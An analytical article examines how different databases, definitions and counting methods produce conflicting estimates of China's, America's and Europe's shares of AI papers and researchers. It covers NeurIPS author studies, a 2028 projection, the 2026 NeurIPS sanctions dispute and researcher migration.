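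If the white paper's total includes all of Hook's papers, about 28% of the other 894,500 are Chinese. China would then have 40% of the papers that are centrally about AI, but a considerably smaller share of those that apply it in other fields. This fits China Daily's report that China is strong in engineering and in earth and environmental science, while Europe and America do better in the life sciences, which produce a very large number of papers.

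The comparison is imprecise because neither Yicai nor China Daily names the white paper's database or explains how the white paper credits papers to countries. China Daily also says it counted journal papers, while Yicai says publications, which could include conference papers. A better test is to compare two counts from Dimensions. Using a broader definition, Draux found about two and a half times as many Chinese papers for 2023 as Hook found for 2024, and most of that gap must come from the difference in definition.

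Analysts at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, have warned for years that comparisons of countries in AI depend on how analysts identify AI research and which datasets they use. In *AI Definitions Affect Policymaking*, Murdick, Dunham and Melot (2020) built a simple model of national competition in AI, and its results depended strongly on both choices.

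A count based on a narrow definition of AI isn't necessarily more accurate, because it can leave out some of the field's central work and still include papers that have little to do with AI. CSET's *Identifying AI Research* compares several ways of finding English-language AI papers and recommends software trained on arXiv's subject labels. The other methods missed more papers from important AI conferences and made far more mistakes on science and engineering preprints.

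A count also depends on which languages it covers. According to *Studying Tech Competition Through Research Output*, the think tank CSET merges six sources, one of which supplies research in Chinese, so its results can differ from those of analysts who use a single database. Our World in Data's *Scholarly publications in artificial intelligence* (2025), which republishes CSET's figures, lists theses among the works counted. Chinese-language theses would add a lot of student work to China's total, and an English-only count would miss all of it. But CSET has not tested how well Chinese keyword searches find AI papers, so it is unclear how much of this extra material belongs in a count of AI research.

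### Dividing a paper between countries

Many papers have authors in more than one country. CSET credits each of those countries with a full paper, which is called whole counting. Fractional counting instead divides the paper among the countries in proportion to their number of authors. *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (Hung, 2025) gives the example of a paper with four authors in the United States, one in China and one in France. Under fractional counting, the United States gets four-sixths of a paper, and China and France get one-sixth each. Under whole counting, each country gets one paper, so this single paper adds three to the combined national totals.

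Whole counting favours countries that collaborate a lot, even when they contribute only one author out of ten. It can also inflate the total for a group of countries. Adding up the national figures for Europe, for example, counts a paper by a German and a Frenchman twice. Fractional counting avoids both problems, but it doesn't settle how to credit an author who has jobs in two countries. Hung points out that the credit then depends on how the database recorded the affiliations.

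Fractional counting would make only a modest difference to China's total. Yicai reports that Chinese and American researchers wrote 12,200 AI papers together in 2024, about 4.5% of China's total in the white paper. Fractional counting would remove only part of China's credit for those papers. The loss would be proportionally larger for the United States, whose total is smaller, but still far smaller than the elevenfold difference between the white paper's figures and Hook's.

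Hung used the OECD's fractional counts of papers in OpenAlex, a free rival to Dimensions. The counts include only papers tagged "AI" or "machine learning", so they leave out papers on computer vision or speech recognition that have neither tag. China's share was 33.1% in 2024 and 35.9% in 2025. In 2025 the EU had 12.4%, the United States 12.0% and Britain 2.7%, which together is well below China's share. The 2025 figures are provisional because papers from late in the year can take months to reach the database.

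Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) also uses OpenAlex for its yearly collection of AI statistics, but its *AI Index Report 2026* gives China only 17.8% of AI papers in 2024. The count covers about 258,000 English-language computer science papers and uses whole counting.

Missing data explains about 11 of the 15 percentage points between Hung's and Stanford HAI's figures for China's share. For 39.3% of the papers in Stanford HAI's count, the database doesn't show what country the authors work in. That percentage jumped in 2024, probably because the records changed. Leaving those papers out raises China's share to about 29%. Hung's shares add up to 100% across countries, so they must already exclude such papers. The definition and the counting method can account for the rest of the gap. The 29% figure assumes that papers with no country listed come from the same places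 as the others, which may not be true.

In Stanford HAI's figures, Europe and the United States together have 18.3% of papers, slightly more than China. Whole counting could easily produce a lead that small, and HAI's "Europe" probably includes countries outside the EU. Still, of the four counts, only this one doesn't clearly support Hook's finding that China publishes at least as much as the West.

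| Count | Database | What counts as AI | World total, 2024 | China's share, 2024 | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hook | Dimensions | Rule unpublished, apparently strict | 60,000 | About 40% | AI applied in other fields |
| Hung | OpenAlex | Papers tagged AI or machine learning | Shares only | 33% | Company research that never reaches the database |
| Stanford HAI | OpenAlex | AI within computer science, in English | 258,000 | 18%, or 29% of papers with a known country | Authors' country in 39% of cases |
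| White paper, as reported by Yicai | Not named | AI and its uses in science | 954,500 | 29% | Unclear without the database and rules |

In Hung's series, China's share fell from 28.7% in 2010 to 17.0% in 2015, then rose again. A fall this steep may have more to do with which papers the database collected than with changes in Chinese research. A chart that starts in 2015 shows a much larger rise than one that starts in 2010.

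### Researchers counted from their papers

In Hook's totals, China has three times as many active AI researchers as the United States. Two other teams have used published papers to count researchers in both countries, and neither found a ratio close to that.

In *China and the U.S. produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together*, AlShebli, Memon and colleagues used Microsoft Academic Graph, the database that OpenAlex replaced. They classed someone as an AI scientist if the person had written at least three papers, most of them about AI. They found 362,929 AI scientists for 2000 to 2021, including 105,103 in China and 94,363 in the United States. Scientists with posts in both countries are included in both figures.

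China was already ahead before ChatGPT appeared, but only by 11%. AlShebli and colleagues attribute its lead to rapid growth in the last five years of their data. The United States still published about 43% more AI papers than China over the whole period. The three-paper rule leaves out the newest authors, which matters for a country with as many students as China.

The other count, by the Shenzhen company Dongbi Data and the China investment office of the United Nations Industrial Development Organization, puts the United States ahead. TMTPOST's *China Narrows AI Talent Gap With U.S. as Research Enters Engineering Phase* (2025) reports that the United States has more than 63,000 AI researchers and that China has 52,000, up from under 10,000 in 2015. Asia Business Daily's *Half of the World's Top 100 AI Talents Are Chinese* repeats those totals as figures for 2024.

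Dongbi's definition is much more selective than Hook's appears to be. The count covers 96,961 papers from 2015 to 2024. Peng reports in *Meet some of the Chinese AI scientists dominating the field* that these papers came from leading journals and top conferences. The count leaves out most papers in ordinary journals and the people who wrote them.

TMTPOST describes the 52,000 as China's research workforce, but the Chinese and American totals almost certainly include people who published at any time in the decade. The two totals add up to 115,000 people, and Dongbi's collection has only 14,786 papers from 2024. If the totals covered only people active that year, each paper would need an average of nearly eight authors from those two countries alone, none of whom appeared on any other paper.

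Two countries can have similar numbers of people who have worked in AI over many years but very different numbers active now. In an invented example, one country has 10,000 active researchers every year, of whom 2,000 leave annually and are replaced. After ten years, 28,000 people have worked there. Another country starts with 3,000 researchers, adds 3,000 a year and loses nobody, so it ends with 30,000. It now has three times as many active researchers as the first, but only 7% more people have ever worked in the field there. No real country keeps all its researchers, but a similar pattern could explain much of the difference between Hook's ratio and AlShebli's.

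Dongbi's American total may also be a little high. TMTPOST cites Microsoft's 2,461 AI researchers as an example of American strength, but it also reports that the company's 714 researchers in China are 29% of its worldwide total, so 2,461 appears to be the worldwide figure. If Dongbi assigned people to countries by their employer's headquarters, its American total includes hundreds of people in China, as well as people at other American companies' offices in Europe. The error would probably be a few thousand at most, too small to erase a lead of 11,000.

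### Why the AI Index puts America first

In its chapter on research, Stanford HAI lists as a main finding that the United States is "still home to more AI talent than any other country". It also reports that China leads in papers and citations. A reader who knows the claims in The Economist would naturally conclude that Stanford HAI and Digital Science disagree about who has more researchers.

Stanford HAI's talent figures leave out China. They come from Zeki, a company that gathers data on people who work in AI and, according to the section that presents the figures, identifies talent "outside of China". The statement at the front of the chapter doesn't include this warning. Tech.co's *US Is Starting to Suffer AI Talent Brain Drain* (2025) describes the same gap in a report by Zeki itself, which covered about 800,000 people in 115 countries but not China. Zeki's data can show that the United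 States has more AI talent than India or Germany, but not that it has more than China.

Zeki finds people through research papers, data repositories and new models, so it can count some engineers who rarely publish. It counts 220,520 AI authors and inventors in the United States, 50,460 in India and 48,520 in Germany. Healthcare, bioinformatics and software engineering are among their most common specialities, and only 42% of those in the United States have a doctorate. Stanford HAI labels them "top" authors and inventors in its charts, but they are a far larger group than the NeurIPS authors whom other studies call top researchers.

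The two sources contradict each other on Europe. Hook counts twice as many active AI researchers in the EU as in the United States. In Zeki's data, the eight EU countries that Stanford HAI charts have about 120,500 people, little more than half the American total. Adding the other EU members would narrow the gap but probably not close it. Zeki's wider definition seems to raise the American count relative to the EU's, which would make sense if many American AI workers are at companies that publish little.

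These overlaps give a very rough estimate of how many people Zeki would count in China. Zeki's total is 22 times Hook's for the United States and at least six times Hook's for the EU. Multiplying Hook's 30,000 Chinese researchers by the American ratio gives 660,000 people, and using the European ratio gives about 180,000. Zeki's American total of 220,520 falls between the two. The European ratio may be the better guide, because companies' share of AI papers is about 18% in China, close to Europe's 17% and well below the roughly one quarter in the United States. That would put China and the United States fairly close together, but the estimate is much too rough to rank them.

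Stanford HAI's per-person figures are safer to rely on. Switzerland ranks first, with 110 AI authors and inventors per 100,000 people. China would need about 1.5 million to match that rate, more than twice the higher of the two guesses.

### Interface's count of AI workers

*Talent in, Talent out* (2026), by the European think tank Interface, has a similar gap. It describes a "US-India duopoly" in the size of the AI workforce. Its data come from Revelio Labs, which collects public professional profiles and job advertisements. In September 2025 Revelio had records for 616 million workers, of whom Interface classed 1.6 million as AI professionals.

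China is not among the 84 countries in the brief, although Hong Kong and Taiwan are. Few people in China use the professional networking sites that Revelio relies on. Interface calls China's absence "a data limitation, not an empirical finding" about its workforce. A graduate of Tsinghua University in Beijing can therefore appear in the data while working in California and drop out after taking a job in China.

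The brief is more useful for showing how much a count of AI workers depends on the definition. Interface sorts people into three tiers. Tier 0 contains people in non-technical jobs at AI companies and people in neighbouring fields who have shown an interest in AI. Tier 1 contains software developers and data scientists who may use basic machine learning. Tier 2 contains only people who research, build or apply deep learning, the technique behind modern AI systems.

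India has more people than the United States in tiers 0 and 1 but fewer in tier 2, so which country ranks first depends on the tiers counted. Germany has about 117,000 people in all three tiers but only about 17,000 in tier 2. Zeki's figure for Germany is 48,520, while Hook's total for the entire EU is 20,000. None of these differences is due to China's absence.

Tier 2 comes closest to what most people mean by an AI researcher, but it is also the tier most exposed to error. Interface used a language model, Llama 3.1, to assign each profile to a tier. The model was right on 80 of 100 test profiles that people had classified by hand. Interface considers the overall trends reliable, and they may be if the mistakes go in both directions equally. But tier 1 is much larger than tier 2. If the model wrongly put a tenth of Germany's 75,000 tier 1 workers in tier 2, for example, they would make up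 7,500 of the 17,000 people there.

### Which disagreements would remain

The head counts are easier to compare side by side.

| Count | Who counts | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hook | Active AI researchers, on data to 2024 | 30,000 | 10,000 |
| AlShebli and colleagues | People with three or more papers, mostly on AI, 2000–2021 | 105,103 | 94,363 |
| Dongbi, as reported by TMTPOST | Authors in leading journals and conferences, 2015–2024 | 52,000 | Over 63,000 |
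| Zeki, as reported by Stanford HAI | People with papers, data or models to their name, 2025 | Not covered | 220,520 |
| Interface | AI professionals with public profiles, 2025 | Not covered | First in overall size |

The two 2026 rankings that put the United States first, from Zeki and Interface, don't include China, so they don't contradict The Economist's headline. For the same reason, they are not evidence for or against Digital Science's count.

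Definitions explain most of the remaining differences between the counts. Different definitions of AI can account for much of the spread in the number of papers, and different definitions of a researcher can explain why Europe ranks above America in some counts and below it in others. The period covered matters most for the ratio between China and the United States. Hook's count of active people is the closest of these to what The Economist reported, while the longer-period totals from Dongbi and from AlShebli and colleagues measure how many people have taken part over the years.

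Counts of the people in China and the United States who wrote AI papers in 2025 would differ between Dimensions and OpenAlex even if both counts used the same list of papers, because the databases match names differently and have different gaps in their affiliation data. The totals could differ a lot, but China would probably still rank ahead, at least if the ratio is anywhere near Hook's three to one, since China leads the United States in papers in all four of the recent counts.

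Even if different counts of published AI researchers agreed, they wouldn't show how many AI workers in China never publish. Interface mentions independent estimates that cities like Beijing and Shanghai have more than 500,000 tech workers, but most of them presumably don't work on AI. A fair comparison would need profiles from Chinese recruitment sites, sorted into the same tiers that Interface uses elsewhere.

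## Evidence from NeurIPS authors and the projection for 2028

The Economist's projection for 2028 concerns people with papers at NeurIPS, a much smaller group than any of these head counts cover. Three organisations have traced where such authors studied and where they now work. They used roughly the same method for the 2019, 2022 and 2025 conferences, so their results can show how the balance at the top of the field has changed, within the limits of data from one conference.

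### MacroPolo's method

MacroPolo's researchers drew a random sample of authors from one year's accepted papers and looked up where each had earned a first degree, gone to graduate school and found work. They defined origin by the country of the first degree, so a woman from Nanjing who went to college in Ohio would count as American. Three years later they repeated the exercise with a new sample and compared the results.

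In an early version, MacroPolo (2019) divided work at the 2018 conference into two tiers. Chinese-born researchers did about 25% of the work in the wider tier but were only 10 of the 113 authors whose papers the organisers picked for talks. The first full edition, MacroPolo's *America’s Got AI Talent* (2020), used a sample from NeurIPS 2019, which contained 675 authors according to a follow-up by the Carnegie Endowment (2025). The second, *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023), covered NeurIPS 2022.

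MacroPolo closed in 2025, and two successors applied its method to that year's NeurIPS conference. The Economist drew 600 papers at random and used AI and manual searches to find the education histories of almost 4,000 authors. Damien Ma and Binyi Yang of Carnegie China traced over 10,000 of the conference's 25,677 authors for the Carnegie Endowment's *Who’s Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, published in September 2026. The exact number is 10,280, according to 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026), a Chinese news site's summary of an article Ma wrote for The Washington Post.

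Ma and Yang could cover so many people because they did not have to search the web for each one. They used OpenReview, where researchers submit papers to NeurIPS and list their own career histories (Stan, 2026, *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds*). AI coding tools helped process the data, and people checked the results.

NeurIPS accepted 1,428 papers in 2019, 2,671 in 2022 and 5,823 in 2025, by Carnegie China's count. The organisers' fact sheet, from NeurIPS (2025), lists 5,290 acceptances out of 21,575 submissions. Carnegie China's higher figure probably includes the conference's smaller tracks. Reviewers still reject about three-quarters of submissions, so the odds for any one paper have hardly changed. But because the conference accepted four times as many papers, the group counted as "top AI researchers" was far larger in 2025 than in 2019.

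### Where top researchers studied and where they work

The table gives the main results. The decimals for 2022 and 2025 come from The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds*.

| Conference and study | First degree in China | Working in China | Working in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, MacroPolo | 29% | 10.6% | Nearly 60% |
| 2022, as Carnegie China reports it | 46% | 27.1% | 46.4% |
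| 2025, The Economist | 51% | 37% | 32% |
| 2025, Carnegie China | 57% | 40.6% | 34.2% |

In both 2025 studies, China is well ahead as the place where top researchers start out. The share with American first degrees fell from about 20% in 2019 to 12% in The Economist's sample and 13% in Carnegie China's. Nine of the ten universities that produced the most authors in The Economist's sample were Chinese. Tsinghua University accounted for 4% of the authors, compared with 1% for MIT, the leading American institution.

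The two studies differ on whether this rise is slowing. China's share of first degrees grew by 17 or 18 points between 2019 and 2022 (MacroPolo's figure for 2022 was 47%). After that it grew by another 11 points according to Carnegie China, but by only 4 or 5 according to The Economist. The difference matters for any forecast because future authors will come from today's undergraduates.

They may also disagree about America's dependence on Chinese graduates. In The Economist's sample, about 35% of authors at American institutions had a Chinese first degree, and as many had an American one. KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* gives a figure of 38% from the Paulson Institute, the organisation behind MacroPolo, probably for 2022. If so, the Chinese share fell slightly, whereas Carnegie China found a rise of four points. With samples of this size, a change of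 three or four points in a subgroup is weak evidence of either a rise or a fall.

The shift in where top researchers work is too large to dismiss because of such doubts. In 2019 American institutions employed nearly six times as many top researchers as Chinese ones, and in 2025 China was ahead. Some of the American lead in 2019 arose because MacroPolo classified institutions by the location of their headquarters, so a researcher at Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing would have counted toward the American total. But there cannot have been enough such people to produce a sixfold lead.

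### Whether The Economist counted only lead authors

In its text, The Economist describes its 37% and 32% figures as shares of "the world's top AI researchers," based on NeurIPS authors. The figures probably cover only lead authors.

In the interactive version of the article, The Economist charts top researchers by country, with 2,152 in China, 1,810 in the United States and 5,763 across all countries. *The AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the Japanese bank MUFG, reprints the chart with a note that country means where each study's first author works. The total fits that description, since it is only 60 short of the number of papers that Carnegie China counted. It is also much larger than the magazine's sample of almost 4,000 people, so the chart must come from a separate count of nearly every paper at the conference.

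China's share of those lead authors is 37.3% and America's is 31.4%. China's share matches the article, but America's would round to 31%, which does not. One possible reason is that the article, which describes people working in Chinese or American "organisations," counted staff at American companies' foreign offices as American. That could easily add half a point. The published shares could instead come from the 4,000 sampled authors and match the chart by coincidence, but this seems less likely.

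A count of lead authors is close to a count of papers. Someone who led two papers may appear twice, while the five other people who worked on each do not appear. Lead authors in AI are often doctoral students, and the professor who runs the laboratory is usually listed last. So many of the "top researchers" in this chart are promising people in their twenties.

The same chart shows 1,810 lead authors for the United States, 550 for the EU's countries and 230 for Britain. The article does not add these up, but they total 2,590, about a fifth more than China's 2,152. Digital Science found that China had more active AI researchers than all three combined, but that lead did not extend to top researchers in 2025. The EU is well ahead of the United States in Hook's count but has fewer than a third as many lead authors at NeurIPS.

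The chart has no separate entry for Hong Kong or Taiwan, so the Chinese total probably includes at least Hong Kong. This could affect whether China or the United States ranks first. The Star's *‘Basically a Chinese racket’* (2026) reports that Hong Kong had 7.7% of the papers at another large AI conference this year. If its share of lead authors at NeurIPS was similar, mainland China had about 1,700, slightly fewer than the United States. This estimate is rough because the conferences may credit papers differently. Including Hong Kong in a Chinese total is reasonable, but comparing two studies could be misleading if only one does so.

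### Why the two 2025 studies differ

China's and America's workplace shares are both about 9% larger in Carnegie China's study than among The Economist's lead authors, so the ratio between them is the same, at 1.19 researchers working in China for every one in America. The rest of the world has 31% of the lead authors but 25% of the people Carnegie China traced. Chinese and American papers may have longer author lists, which would raise the two countries' shares of all authors but not of lead authors. Or researchers elsewhere may be less likely to fill in their full histories on OpenReview.

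The gap in education, 51% against 57%, is harder to explain. Chance could account for some of it. Co-authors often share a background, so 600 papers provide less information than 4,000 unrelated people would. But even in the worst case, where every paper's co-authors had all studied in the same country, the margin of error would be about four points either way, which is smaller than the six-point gap.

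The studies also sampled different things. The Economist picked 600 papers, which had between six and seven authors per paper. The whole conference had only 4.4 different authors per paper, because many people were on several papers. Someone with five papers was about five times as likely to be in The Economist's sample as someone with one. If prolific authors are mostly senior people, fewer of whom studied in China, they would lower the Chinese share.

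Carnegie China's sample, by contrast, is very large but not random, because it leaves out about 15,400 authors without a full career history. Young researchers are more often Chinese, and they may well list their first degrees more reliably than established professors do. A modest bias of this kind would be enough to produce the gap. If 57% of the traced authors and 47% of the others had Chinese first degrees, the share for the whole conference would be 51%.

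A similar bias could reverse the workplace ranking. America would match China overall if it led by just over four points among the people Carnegie China did not trace. The Economist's count of lead authors makes that unlikely, because it covers almost every paper, does not depend on career histories, and gives the same ratio.

### The projection for 2028

The Economist's two-to-one projection assumes that the trend of the past decade continues, but the magazine did not explain how it extended that trend. "The past decade" most likely refers to the data on lead authors, which go back to 2016, while the samples with traced careers begin in 2019. Among all active AI researchers, the ratio is already about 3.6 to one (51,000 to 14,000), according to Digital Science figures quoted by 凤凰网.

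To rise from 1.19 in 2025 to 2 in 2028, the ratio would have to grow by about 19% a year, which is slower than its recent growth. According to Carnegie China's figures, it rose from 0.58 in 2022 to 1.19 in 2025, or about 27% a year. Between 2019 and 2022 it grew by nearly 50% a year, from a very low base. The projection for 2028 depends on how the trend is extended.

| Assumption about 2025 to 2028 | Researchers in China for each one in the United States, 2028 |
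|---|---|
| The ratio grows as fast as from 2022 to 2025 | 2.4 |
| Each country's share changes by as many points as from 2022 to 2025 | 2.5 |
| Growth in the ratio slows by as much as it did last time, to about 15% a year | 1.8 |
| The ratio stops growing | 1.2 |

A ratio of two to one is thus a fairly cautious projection from recent trends, unless the slowdown continues. It also wouldn't require America's numbers to fall. NeurIPS accepted more than twice as many papers in 2025 as in 2022. If the number of authors grew in proportion, America's total rose by about 60% even as its share fell, while China's more than tripled.

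If the rest of the world keeps its 25% of top researchers, China would need 50% to have twice America's share, leaving America with 25%. About nine percentage points would have to move from America to China, roughly two-thirds of the more than 13 points that China gained in the previous three years.

Researchers returning from America could supply only a small part of the projected shift, so most of it has to come from people who have not yet published at NeurIPS. Around 35% of top researchers at American institutions have Chinese first degrees. If nothing else changed, nearly four-fifths of them would have to move to China to give it a two-to-one lead over America. MacroPolo calculated in 2020 that if America had expelled everyone of Chinese origin, it would have lost 29% of its top researchers and China's number would have more than doubled, but America would still have been ahead.

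The best argument for the projection is that many of those people are already in graduate school. Students who started one of China's new AI degrees in 2021 could be well into a doctorate by 2028. American policy can do little to change how many of them there are.

### What could break the trend

China's share of workplaces depends mainly on the share of researchers who start out in China and the proportion of them who stay. In Carnegie China's data these are 57% and 69%, which multiply to 39%, nearly all of China's 41%. China could reach half of the world's total by raising only the first to about 70%, only the second to about 85%, or both, for example to 63% and 77%. None of these looks impossible after the gains of the past three years, but if The Economist is right that China's share of first degrees has risen only slowly since 2022, most of the increase would have to come from more people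 staying.

American visa policy affects that second number. Ma and Yang name tighter restrictions on Chinese graduate students as one likely reason why more now remain in China, along with the growth of China's AI industry. The News International's *China overtakes US as top workplace for AI researchers* (2026) quotes Ma calling that industry "formidable". In the Washington Post article that 凤凰网 summarises, Ma urges America to revoke the order from President Trump's first term that restricts the entry of Chinese graduate students. If it did, more Chinese graduates might leave again. Stan reports that the Trump administration has instead proposed a fee of $103,265 on new H-1B visas, the main work visa for skilled foreigners.

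Some of the recent shift may also have been a one-time change in who publishes. Google was first in Carnegie China's ranking of institutions for 2022, but in 2025 the top three were Peking University, Tsinghua and South Korea's KAIST. If Google and its rivals have published less since ChatGPT made their research commercially valuable, America's share would have fallen without any researchers leaving. That part of the trend would end once those laboratories had stopped publishing.

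How far Google has fallen depends on how an analyst counts people with two employers. AI World, a European project that counted all the affiliations on NeurIPS 2025 papers, found many authors who combined academic posts with jobs at big AI laboratories. KrASIA cites its ranking, in which Google is second to Tsinghua. A Stanford doctoral student who spends the summer at Google would presumably add to Google's total in that ranking, but someone tracing careers might list only Stanford.

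### Who publishes at NeurIPS and who does not

The Economist warns that NeurIPS may not be representative of the field. Chinese academics often need papers at top conferences to win promotion, so they have a stronger reason to submit. The Chinese practice of releasing AI models openly may also encourage researchers there to publish, while many of the best people in America work at secretive frontier laboratories.

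The first problem can inflate China's total only by adding Chinese researchers whose equals in America or France didn't bother to submit. A promotion rule can make people submit more papers, but it can't make reviewers accept them. The reviewers don't see the authors' names, so Chinese authors at NeurIPS have met the same standard as everyone else.

Secretive laboratories are a bigger problem for the claim that China is already ahead. If Carnegie China's shares hold for all 25,677 authors, about 10,400 work in China and 8,800 in the United States, a gap of around 1,600. The two countries would be level if American companies employed 1,600 more researchers of that standard who do not publish than Chinese companies do, which is quite plausible. The Economist found 483 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5 alone, although that list included marketing, design and leadership staff as well as researchers.

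Unpublished researchers could offset China's present lead, but probably not the two-to-one lead that The Economist projects for 2028, unless frontier laboratories grow a great deal by then. At a conference of the same size, that ratio would mean about 12,800 authors in China and 6,400 in America. America's surplus of unpublished researchers would have to be four times as large as the one needed to offset China's lead today.

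Many of those hidden researchers come from China too. According to The Economist, half of the people on a leaked staff list for Meta's "superintelligence lab" were described as Chinese, and 15% of the GPT-5 contributors had at least one degree from a Chinese institution. Including such people would raise the count of researchers working in America and, at least in Meta's case, the count of top researchers with Chinese first degrees.

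### Other conferences and the most selective papers

Results from other conferences in 2026 are broadly similar. 网易's *ICML 2026全景报告* (2026) reports that Chinese papers dominated at the International Conference on Machine Learning, with Tsinghua and Peking University leading. At the conference that The Star covered, mainland China and Hong Kong together had over half of the papers, and the United States had about 32%. Tsinghua had 332 papers, roughly twice as many as each of the leading American universities.

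That conference was probably the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), because SuanNi's *Tsinghua Tops ICLR 2026; Chinese Universities Claim Top Five* gives Tsinghua almost the same total there, 331. SuanNi credits Chinese institutions with 5,000 papers and American ones with 3,785. These totals are too high to be separate papers, so SuanNi probably counted a paper once for each institution on it. But American institutions had more papers that reviewers rated highly enough for a talk, 222 to China's 158. About 6% of American entries earned a talk, compared with about 3% of Chinese ones.

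This informal tally covers only one conference, but it is consistent with MacroPolo's finding that in 2022 America was still far ahead as a workplace for the top 2% of researchers, even while China was gaining quickly in the top 20%. The Economist's projection concerns the wider group, so China could reach a two-to-one lead there and still be level with America, or behind it, among researchers with the most highly rated papers.

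Researchers at the University of Virginia found a similar general trend using another method. NSDPI's *Artificial Intelligence Knowledge Supply Chain* compares where top AI researchers trained, what they published and where they worked. It finds that the supply of top researchers is falling in the United States, while both training and retention have increased sharply in China. The shift is therefore unlikely to appear only in NeurIPS data, but the study does not confirm the ratio projected for 2028.

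### The sanctions dispute of 2026

Relying on one conference became a more practical problem in March 2026. On 23 March the NeurIPS Foundation released a handbook for that year's authors that made submissions conditional on compliance with American sanctions, according to the timeline in Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026). The handbook linked to a US Treasury search tool covering many kinds of restrictions. The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) reports that the tool lists dozens of Chinese entities, including major telecoms firms and the AI companies Megvii and CloudWalk, and that the rule appeared to ban their collaborators as well. Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC were also affected, according to The Standard's *China boycotts top AI conference after ban on papers*.

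It isn't clear that the law required anything so broad. Caixin Global notes that the Treasury clarified in 2004 that ordinary peer review and copyediting were allowed, and that the legal risk lay in substantially rewriting a sanctioned party's work or co-authoring with it.

Chinese organisations responded within days. On 25 March the China Computer Federation called on researchers not to submit papers or do academic work for the conference. The Chinese Association of Automation did the same, and the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the country's largest scientific federation, accused NeurIPS of "injecting political hegemony into academic exchange," as The Star's *China tech groups call for boycott of top AI conference* (2026) reports.

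CAST also stopped paying for travel to NeurIPS and said that it would not count papers from the 2026 conference when deciding on future research funding, according to *AI Research Is Getting Harder to Separate From Geopolitics*. At least six scholars publicly turned down invitations to help run the reviewing. If Chinese academics submit to NeurIPS partly because the papers help their careers, as The Economist describes, CAST's decision not to count those papers gives them a reason to submit elsewhere.

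The foundation quickly withdrew the broad rule. On 27 March it apologised and blamed a miscommunication with its lawyers, according to The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion apology*. It was unclear at the time whether CAST would reverse its own measures.

Another conference, the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence, offers some evidence on how Chinese researchers react to official disapproval. The China Computer Federation had lowered its ranking of the conference, and such rankings matter a lot in Chinese academic careers. According to *IJCAI 2026 复盘局*, a report on the Chinese technology site Leiphone (雷峰网), Chinese researchers did not submit fewer papers as a result and submitted more than anyone else, but visa problems kept many of them from attending. However, a lower ranking is milder than a boycott, and nobody had accused that conference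 of discriminating against Chinese companies.

NeurIPS 2026 is taking place in Sydney, Paris and Atlanta in December, as NeurIPS (2026) announced in its October newsletter. Relations with China have evidently not broken down altogether, since Liu Tie-Yan became the first invited speaker from a university or research institute in mainland China, according to 网易's *NeurIPS 2026 首度跨三洲办会！刘铁岩成国内高校院所特邀演讲第一人* (2026).

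One invited speaker is weak evidence about thousands of authors, and no breakdown of the 2026 authors by country seems to have appeared by early December. Based on the 2025 figures, a 16% fall in the number of authors from China would erase the country's lead over America. A partial boycott could therefore reverse the ranking even if no researchers changed jobs.

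## Who stays in China, who leaves and who returns

In 2019 most NeurIPS authors with a first degree from China worked or studied at American institutions. By 2025 more than two-thirds of such authors worked in China. Some of the change came from people returning, but most probably came from people who never left.

### Staying for graduate school

*Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) reports that 37% of the Chinese-origin researchers in MacroPolo's 2019 sample were at Chinese institutions and 56% at American ones. The Carnegie Endowment puts the share working in China at 57% in 2022 and 69% in 2025. City AM reports The Economist's 2025 figure as nearly 70%, more than double the share in 2019. Doubling 37% would give 74%, so The Economist presumably used a slightly lower figure for 2019, about a third.

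The Economist also found that the share of Chinese-origin authors with foreign graduate degrees who had returned to China rose from 12% in 2019 to 28% in 2025.

These figures allow a rough estimate of where the change happened. City AM reports that around three-fifths of the 2025 group continued their studies in China. If the other two-fifths went abroad and 28% of them returned, returners would account for about 11 of the 69 percentage points. The other 58 points would have to come from those who studied in China, so about 95% of them must have stayed there to work.

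If home-trained researchers were as likely to stay in 2019 as they were later, only about 30% of that year's group did graduate work in China. Doubling that share to 60%, with the return rate still at 12%, would have raised overall retention from 37% to about 62%. So roughly four-fifths of the rise since 2019 came from more people choosing a Chinese graduate school, and the rest from more people coming home.

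The students in Digital Science's count publish from Chinese universities, so most are probably past the point at which people tend to leave. If they resemble the NeurIPS authors, nearly all will stay in China, though not necessarily in research.

Carnegie's retention rates are 89% for the United States, 77% for South Korea and 60% for Europe. Only 13% of the world's top researchers took their first degree in America, and those who stayed make up about 12% of the world's total. Since 34% of the total work in America, about two-thirds of the top researchers there took their first degree abroad, compared with about 3% of those in China.

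China has tried to attract more foreign researchers. The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) mentions a new visa for scientists and lucrative research grants. Future Campus, summarising Hook's 2025 report, says China already leads partly by "attracting international talent". Among NeurIPS authors, this is true only if "international talent" includes Chinese researchers returning home.

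### A hundred researchers in America

Conference samples can exaggerate how many people return. Suppose 100 Chinese graduates earn doctorates in America, 20 go home and 80 stay. If half of those who stay join companies that don't publish, a later conference sample would draw on 20 people in China and 40 in America, so a third would seem to have returned rather than a fifth.

Sheehan and Zhuang avoided this problem by tracking people instead of papers. The 2019 sample of 675 authors included 100 Chinese-origin researchers at American institutions, and in 2025 Sheehan and Zhuang looked up where each of them worked. Eighty-seven were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese companies or universities, and three were in other countries. Of those who stayed, 41 worked for companies, 40 were professors, and six were doctoral students or postdocs.

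On average, therefore, fewer than two people out of 100 left for China each year. In the past, about 90% of Chinese researchers who came to America for a doctorate stayed for the long term, so 87% is a small decline. Sheehan told KrASIA that America's success in keeping them was "honestly quite surprising", given the political tension of those years.

With only 100 people, the true rate could plausibly be from about 80% to 92%. MacroPolo also classified employers by headquarters, so a few of the 100 may have been working for Microsoft in Beijing all along. More importantly, everyone in the group was already established enough in 2019 to have a paper at NeurIPS, so their careers can't show whether a student finishing college in Wuhan today would go to America. Sheehan and Zhuang see signs that fewer students are going.

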